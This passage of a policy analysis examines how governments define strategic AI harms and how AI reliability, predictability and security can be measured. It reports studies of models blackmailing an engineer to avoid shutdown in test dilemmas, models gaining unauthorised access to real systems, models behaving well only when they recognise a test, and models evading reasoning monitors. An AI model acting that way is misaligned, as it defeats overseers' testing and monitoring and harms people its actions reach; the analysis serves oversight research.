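However, developers must report some events that have hurt nobody. For example, it is a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such an incident would not count as strategic if the definition required harm to cross a border.

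### The EU's "systemic risk"

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to their "high-impact capabilities" (part of the definition appears in Springlex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models*). The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many companies that build products on the same model.

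The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage in euros. Instead, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Systemic Risk (AI Definition)*, a set of online notes, describes this threshold as a proxy for capability, chosen for clarity rather than scientific precision. The European Commission can also designate models below it. California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher, so a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would be presumed systemic in the EU but would not count as a frontier model in California.

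The EU's code of practice for these models, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to 10 July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign it agree to assess four named risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

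Of the EU's four named harms, only manipulation has no counterpart in California's definition. It could cover a deepfake campaign run from inside or outside the EU. Because the Act mentions fundamental rights, it could also cover discrimination that spread widely enough through products sharing a model. The EU's definition is therefore the broadest of those in force, which makes it harder for a company to know which harms it must look for beyond the four named ones.

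### Executive Order 14409 and the June memorandum

The US federal government has no comparable definition of harm. Executive Order 14409, which called for voluntary reviews of new models on 2 June 2026, instead defines a class of models by what they can do to computers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold for designating a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

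The voluntary reviews apply only to covered models, before developers release them to other trusted partners. The order explicitly creates no "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Because the test is classified, neither the public nor a foreign government can check where the threshold is.

The order also directs agencies to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Although these are local, domestic institutions, the White House included their computers in an order about national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack.

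The asset side is clearer in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which followed on 5 June. It directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some of the Biden administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Agencies must also protect frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The memorandum is meant to prevent, among other things, the theft of model weights, which California does not require developers to report as a critical safety incident if nobody is killed or injured. "Strategic" here largely means keeping an advantage over other countries, whereas Castro wants to protect every country from a shared danger.

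### The bills in Congress

Congress has not settled the matter. By mid-September 2026 House committees had approved 11 AI bills and none had reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. As of 4 December there were three serious proposals for frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared:

- The FRONTIER Act, in Lori Trahan's revised version, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the original in July but has not formally backed the revision.
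- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Officials could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, so officials would decide much of what counts as too dangerous. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that June's voluntary scheme has become less voluntary in practice. CBS News reported the creation of a White House task force in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Without waiting for Congress, the force has given frontier developers until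 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

While Congress was drafting these bills, criminals and others were using AI agents to break into computers in many countries. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's article *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack.

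Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen nearly eightfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but it isn't possible to tell how many from the reports alone. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*.

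These attacks easily pass the border test, but they fit California's definition badly because it was written for a single enormous event and can miss many small ones. If each of the 830 Japanese breaches cost its victim $2 million (an invented figure), the total would be $1.66 billion, well over the threshold, but no single incident would come near it. The definition may also exclude many of the attacks because the attackers were probably supervising their agents. And a cheap open model may have taken far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, in which case it wouldn't count as a frontier model. Executive Order 14409 fits better because it addresses hacking, but early government access to the most capable American models does nothing about a cheap model that criminals have already downloaded.

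The British agency also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. That somewhat weakens Castro's reasoning, because it means a government can do a lot about this cross-border harm without foreign help, by getting its own hospitals and companies to install updates.

### Eight cases compared

On all four questions, Castro's examples and the others look roughly like this:

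| Case | Does it cross a border? | How large is the harm? | Can anyone reverse it? | Does it change another state's view of its own security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car crash | No | One or a few people | Not for the victims, but a regulator can stop the fleet | No |
| Biased lending model | Rarely | Thousands of applicants | Mostly, by reassessing and compensating them | No |
| Domestic deepfake | No | Up to a whole electorate | Partly; a correction helps, but few countries rerun elections | Rarely |
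| Foreign-run deepfake | The culprits do; the damage may not | Up to a whole electorate | Partly, as above | Yes |
| Flawed app sold worldwide | Yes | Possibly hundreds of people | Mostly, by an update or recall | No |
| AI-assisted pathogen | Yes | Up to millions of deaths | No | Yes |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks, autumn 2026 | Yes | Many small losses, large in total | Owners can restore systems but not recover stolen secrets | Yes, above all when the targets are infrastructure |
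| Failure of one country's power grid or payment system | No | Millions of people | Usually within days, though not for anyone who died | Yes, if it has a hostile neighbour |

The pathogen is the most clearly strategic harm. It scores highest on every question, and nobody can recall a virus once it is released. The lending model is nearly as clearly not strategic. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over allegations that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, and no other country had any reason to be involved.

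Deepfakes are harder to classify because the same clip can belong in either row. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, publicly admitted about five weeks later that he was behind them. The calls would have sounded the same if they had come from a foreign intelligence service. When hackers posted a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in March 2022 showing President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender, the war made the strategic purpose obvious. In peacetime, a government may have to respond before it knows whether the problem is domestic. Castro puts "the use of deepfakes in domestic politics" on the domestic side, but the phrase describes the target, not who made the fake.

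### How a product fault becomes strategic

Some product harms also become strategic as the product spreads. In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Legally this was a defective product, but airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations on several continents. The damage depended much more on who shared a supplier than on national borders. Chinese companies mostly escaped because few of them were CrowdStrike customers.

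When products share a supplier, many can fail at once, even if each fails no more often than before. Suppose that 200 hospitals each use a scheduling system that fails on one day in a thousand. If the systems are independent, an average of 0.2 hospitals are down each day, and ten will practically never fail together. If instead all 200 systems run on the same AI model and fail whenever it does, the average is still 0.2, but about once every three years all 200 hospitals lose their systems on the same day. A regulator who looks only at each product's failure rate will miss this difference, which would matter greatly to a health minister. The EU's phrase about risks that spread "across the value chain" at least alludes to this problem, which the border test leaves out.

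Whether a harm is strategic can depend as much on who the customers are as on how many there are. In 2018 people noticed that a map of exercise routes published by Strava, a fitness app, showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan, because soldiers had been wearing trackers on their runs. Castro lists privacy among the domestic issues, which fits most of the app's users but not the soldiers.

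A fault can also become strategic without spreading, because the model behind it has improved. A trick that gets round a chatbot's safeguards is an embarrassment if the chatbot can only produce offensive text, but it is far more serious if the model can give expert-level help with a pathogen. A regulator who classified models correctly in 2024 could therefore be wrong to classify their successors the same way.

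### Bias, surveillance and the other institutions

Calling some harms strategic may lead governments to give others lower priority. Ministers have limited time and budgets, and "strategic" sounds more important than "domestic", although a biased system can ruin more lives than most cyberattacks do. Britain's testing institute gave up any role in addressing bias when it became the AI Security Institute. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover bias only if it contributes to a catastrophe.

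The natural reply is that the label "strategic" divides the work without ranking the harms. Castro assigns biased algorithms to each country's own regulators and courts, which know the local law and can reach the company responsible, but he doesn't claim that bias is unimportant. This reply is fairly convincing in the American states. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and the RAISE Act is unusual in dealing with catastrophe. Massachusetts was able to pursue Earnest without a frontier AI law or any agreement with China.

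The reply is much weaker where a government is also holding the other institution back. The US Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury, so the administration can't easily argue that it leaves bias to the states. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but its high-risk rules, which cover credit scoring, were delayed and have yet to start. Lenders still have to obey older laws against discrimination, but the delay affects the part of the Act that would deal most directly with a biased lending model.

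It fails most clearly when the institution that should protect people is the one harming them. The Dutch tax authority selected childcare-benefit claims for checks using a risk-scoring algorithm that considered nationality, among other factors. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, many of whom fell into debt, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021. Dutch journalists, members of parliament and courts were able to expose it, though they took years. A person under surveillance by a security service has fewer options. Even the AI Act exempts national security, and Castro's proposal would leave Chinese institutions to protect Chinese citizens from AI surveillance by the Chinese state.

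Surveillance can also cross borders, since governments buy surveillance systems from foreign companies and use them to watch dissidents who have moved abroad. An official who says that another body is responsible for bias or surveillance should be able to name that body and cite a case it has decided against the government.

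## How can the stability and predictability of an AI system be measured?

A government that wants to prevent strategic harms has to know how often an AI system fails and in what circumstances, but Castro proposes no way to measure this.

A system is stable if its behavior stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. A developer can test this by rewording requests, running long tasks, repeating one task many times, or comparing the system before and after an update or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). A system is predictable if the developer can say in advance when it will fail and what the next model will be able to do.

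A system can be stable and predictable without being good. A booking agent that overcharges every customer by 10% is stable and, once somebody has noticed the error, easy to predict. By contrast, AI's sudden success in mathematics was mostly good news, though hardly any forecaster expected it. Stability and predictability also need separate measurements, because a system can have one without the other. The result of a coin toss is unstable, yet anyone can predict that roughly half of a thousand tosses will be heads. A program may give the same answer every time for reasons nobody understands, then fail unexpectedly the first time a customer writes in Portuguese.

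### Measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) proposes twelve measures for AI agents, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It groups them under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency and robustness together come close to what Castro might mean by "stable".

The simplest measure is outcome consistency. The researchers run each task several times and work out *p*, the share of runs that succeed. The score is the average, over all tasks, of

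(2*p* − 1)²

The consistency score for a task equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. The first always solves the same six tasks out of ten and never solves the other four, so it scores 1. The second solves each task in three out of five runs, so it scores 0.04. A user can give the first agent only the tasks it can solve. With the second, five attempts at a task will include at least one success 99% of the time, but all five will succeed only 8% of the time. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so a high consistency score doesn't mean that an agent performs well.

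Other consistency measures compare how the agent reaches its result. One uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, to compare how often the agent takes each type of action. Another counts the edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into another. A third measures how much cost and running time vary.

For robustness, the researchers change something that should not matter and see how much of its accuracy the agent keeps:

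*R* = min(accuracy after the change ÷ accuracy before it, 1)

They apply this ratio to reworded instructions, new formats for tools and data, and faults such as connection timeouts. If an agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when requests are reworded, it scores 0.75.

The ratio can miss instability, however, because it compares averages. Suppose an agent solves tasks 1 to 80 out of 100 in the original wording, and tasks 21 to 100 after the rewording. Its accuracy is 80% both times, so it gets a perfect score although its result has changed on 40 tasks. Similarly, a software update can leave accuracy unchanged while removing some failures and introducing just as many new ones. To detect this, the developer would have to count the tasks whose outcome changed.

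The predictability measures rely on the agent's own confidence. When it finishes a task, the researchers ask it how likely it is to have succeeded. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80%. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. The Brier score combines the two:

*P* = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the stated confidence, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and answers "70%" every time has perfect calibration and a respectable score of 0.79, but its answers don't help the user tell which tasks went wrong. The agent also states its confidence only after doing the work, which is fine for a draft that a person will check but too late to stop it from deleting a database.

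For safety, a language model looks through the record of each task for broken rules, such as an unauthorised change to a booking, and rates the worst violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The score is

*S* = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere cannot hide a rare disaster. But the safety score is itself an average, so an agent that commits a grave violation in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Its severity scale also stops at the level of a serious billing error or data leak, so a failed power grid would count as no worse.

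### What the reliability tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 problems for a general assistant that browses the web and handles files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. The team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each model did every task five times. Where possible, the team set the model's deliberate randomness to zero, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load.

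Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same types of action on each attempt but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of doing a task. Most models handled broken tools well, but some had trouble with reworded requests, though one might expect the opposite.

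Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than their predecessors. Rule violations became much rarer, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

When the researchers put the faulty airline tasks back in, the agents looked less predictable, because an agent that was confident and right seemed overconfident whenever the answer key was wrong. Some apparent unreliability therefore comes from errors in the test.

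These results come from two benchmarks, each run with a single set of connecting software, and other software might have produced different results. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate those that companies released in autumn 2026, so the plateau may have ended since. The study left out deliberate attacks, which require different tests.

### Bias and variance

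A low consistency score shows that an agent fails erratically, but not whether its failures lean in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two with a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, with each summed over all the questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

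For multiple-choice questions they measured error by cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. The equation then becomes

E[CE(*y*, *f*)] = KL(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + E[KL(*f̄* ‖ *f*)]

where *y* is the right answer, *f* is the set of probabilities the model gives in one run, and *f̄* is their average over many runs (strictly, an average of logarithms). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance.

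Suppose a model's code passes an automatic check in 80% of runs on a coding task. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.8 and the target is 1. The squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. They add up to an error of 0.2, of which variance makes up 80%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, covering science, general knowledge, software bugs and AI risk, including how a model would respond to being disconnected. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. The difficulty of long tasks does not fully explain this, because when the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer half was much more incoherent but about as accurate.

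Larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a bowl-shaped function step by step. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned where the minimum was sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently.

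Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will tend to look like industrial accidents rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is plausible for the tasks they chose, but it is weaker as a general forecast because every task on which bias could be measured had a clear right answer. The researchers also think the models were trained toward roughly the right goal, and they expect bias to dominate when a developer trains a model for the wrong one.

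Incoherence also measures variance as a share of the error, not as an absolute amount. If the model in the coding example had passed 20% of the time instead of 80%, its variance would still have been 0.16, but its error would have been 0.8 and its incoherence 20%. A model whose pass rate improved from 20% to 80% would fail a quarter as often with the same variance, but its incoherence would quadruple.

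The distinction is still useful to anyone who runs many copies of a model. Scattered errors tend to cancel out when answers are averaged. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to the 32 they tried. Averaging does not remove a biased error, because every copy of the model may give the same wrong answer. It also only helps with answers, since an agent's actions, such as deleting a database, cannot be averaged.

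### What 10,000 clean tests can show

All these measures come from tasks that models fail fairly often. A developer who wants to rule out a severe failure may have the opposite problem of seeing no failures in testing.

Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests without failing. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance falls below 5% when *p* exceeds about 3 in 10,000, so statisticians call this rate the 95% upper bound. If people use the model 100 million times a day, the test results are compatible with up to about 30,000 failures a day.

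A model that passes all 10,000 tests may never fail in use, but the tests can't establish this. A model that fails once in a million uses has a 99% chance of passing them all, and at 100 million uses a day it would fail about 100 times a day.

If *n* tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To lower the bound to one failure a day at this level of use, the developer would need 300 million clean tests, equal to three days of public use. Safety-critical industries set much stricter targets. American aviation regulators, as Rabanser and colleagues note, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Proving that by testing alone would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. Aviation engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts and the back-ups between them, but a neural network has no comparable list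 of parts.

Even the figure of 30,000 is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that somebody notices every failure. Suppose the 10,000 tests are really 100 scenarios run 100 times each. If failure depends mostly on the scenario, the developer has closer to 100 tests, and the bound rises to about 3%, or 3 million failures a day. After an update, the old tests no longer cover the model in use, so strictly the developer has to start counting again from zero.

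### Whether trained conduct carries over

Since no developer can test every situation, all of them depend on training carrying over from the situations they tried to those they didn't. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic with older Claude models. They used fictional dilemmas in which the model could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. The researchers then gave it extra training of different kinds, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

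| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

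Training on the advice worked as well as training on a set of dilemmas resembling the tests that was 28 times larger, although in the advice the user had to decide and the model only talked. It also gave the best result on a separate, broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate in the tests was close to zero. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. A developer therefore can't tell from a near-zero score alone whether a model's behaviour has improved generally or only in situations like those tested.

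Some of the findings bear directly on stability. Misbehaviour in one of the dilemmas rose when the researchers gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude, which should not have mattered. But training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, improved the model's conduct, and the improvement lasted through later rounds of training. With a large set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The results also depended on how the researchers had prepared the data, in a way that would have been hard to predict. When they left out one step, in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit those principles more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

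Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a gloomier account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to some unfamiliar tests, while Lindsey described what usually happens. Neither offers a rule for predicting which training will carry over, and without one, developers have to test each new model.

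Knowing a model's character does not always let a developer predict its behaviour. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the tests, and a contractor's faulty set-up left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had described both traits in earlier reports, so it knew what kind of failure to expect but not when or where it would happen.

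### Models that recognise a test

Test results can also differ from real use because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass and may still be dangerous in use. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes an influential case from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers then suppressed the internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so some of its good behaviour had apparently depended on recognising the test.

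The problem has since grown. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the testing report released with the model in November 2026, recorded more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

If the model recognises 9,000 of the 10,000 clean tests as tests, and always behaves well when it does, only the other 1,000 are evidence about ordinary use. The bound on the failure rate then rises to 3 in 1,000, or 300,000 failures a day. In practice the developer doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, and if it recognised all of them, the tests would give no useful bound.

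Reading the model's written reasoning used to be a partial remedy, because a model that was thinking about the test often wrote that down. This is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. This may be the best check on evaluation awareness, but researchers would have to find the right activity in each new model.

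### Predicting what the next model can do

Developers and governments also need to predict what AI models will be able to do, since safeguards against a model that can design a pathogen are of little use if they arrive after the model does. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and the general public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, had expected even less.

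Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

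Some predictions did hold up. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks that models can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Most forecasters expected this length to reach three hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. Todd predicted six hours by the end of the year, which looks about right.

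Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a forecast between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how scores grow. When a capability improves at a steady rate, a low score tends to double repeatedly, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who treats the first rise as only two percentage points will expect far too little future progress.

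Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. The research group Epoch AI checked a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecast was close to the result on most benchmarks. For FrontierMath, the forecasters expected 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This is only one test, but an accurate forecast of hacking skill would have been especially useful to a government worried about strategic harms.

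### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Forecasters usually extend a trend, which works badly if the trend is changing. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. Models that reason at length before answering improved about two to three times as fast as the others. However, several curves fitted the data well, so it could not settle on a precise growth rate.

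The most detailed evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

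Estimates of how much AI progress has sped up are very uncertain. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, METR put progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The next twelve months would bring about sixteen months' worth of progress at the old pace if the figure were 1.3, and three years' worth if it were 3. A safety plan that suits one of these rates could be badly wrong for the other.

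Outsiders are in an even worse position, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that the pace has hardly changed apart from one jump, and that the case for acceleration rests partly on unreleased models. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times. In METR's later survey of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

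Late forecasts matter in practice because companies tie their safeguards to thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Using a forecast to decide that a threshold has been met is sensible if the forecast is good.

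### Evidence about rare, severe failures

Measures of consistency, calibration and incoherence can cast doubt on a developer's claim that its model will cause a disaster less than once in 100 million uses. If an agent handles the same refund differently from one run to the next, nobody should assume it will be more consistent when managing a power grid. But these measures can't establish the claim, because they describe common failures in at most a few thousand tasks. A forecast of benchmark scores shows roughly when a dangerous ability will appear, but not how often the model will do harm with it.

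Counting failures can support a claim that an AI system is stable and predictable if there are enough trials. Real use supplies hundreds of millions of trials within days, and the model is less likely to identify them as tests. This method works for failures that do limited damage and that someone will notice, such as wrong refunds. It does not work for a model that might help someone release a pathogen, because the first recorded failure would already be a disaster.

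For harms like that, the most promising evidence comes from several safeguards that the developer has tested separately. If tests show that an agent attempts something destructive in at most 3 of 10,000 uses, and that a monitor misses at most one attempt in 100, then at most 3 attempts per million uses would get through, or up to 300 a day at 100 million daily uses. Adding a permission system that fails one time in 1,000 would reduce this to about one every three days.

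That would be enough to support the developer's claim, which amounts to less than one disaster a day at this level of use, but the multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and they may not. An agent that can tell when somebody is watching could behave well in the tests and hide its reasoning from the monitor in real use, so both safeguards would fail together. The developer would therefore have to measure how often the monitor misses attempts that the agent is trying to hide, which are much harder to catch than careless ones.

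## What would make advanced AI secure, and against whom?

A failure rate of one in a million is reassuring only if nobody is looking for the input that causes the failure. An attacker can try thousands of inputs, keep the one that works and use it every time. A claim that a system is secure therefore has to name an opponent, and Castro's definition does not. "Secure" can mean at least four things for an advanced AI system:

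| What has to hold | Opponent | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can steal the model weights | Hackers, spies and disloyal employees | Hire experts to try to steal them |
| Nobody has tampered with the model or its training | Saboteurs, including suppliers and people who plant training data | Trace the data and every change, and search the model for hidden behaviour |
| The safeguards hold | Users who want dangerous help | Attack the safeguards and count the successes |
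| The model stays inside the environment its developer set for it | The model itself | Have strong models try to get out |

A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might guard its weights closely but sell a chatbot that anyone can talk into explaining how to make explosives.

### RAND's five security levels

Weights are worth stealing because running a model costs far less than training it. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief can also strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot see what the thief does with the model.

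These figures come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which the American think tank RAND (2024) listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. After interviewing 32 experts, its researchers defined five security levels (SLs) by the attacker that each should withstand:

- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack whatever is easy;
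- SL3: criminal syndicates, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee;
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year;
- SL5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight. The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but not on the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

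They also argued about SL4's requirement to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief would need about 230 days to get them out at 100 kilobytes a second. But a data centre that sends its customers a million tokens a second, at roughly four bytes each, needs 4 megabytes a second, and a thief who used all of that capacity would need less than six days. A limit that is tight enough to stop theft may therefore be too tight for a popular product, though it could suit a model that only a few researchers use.

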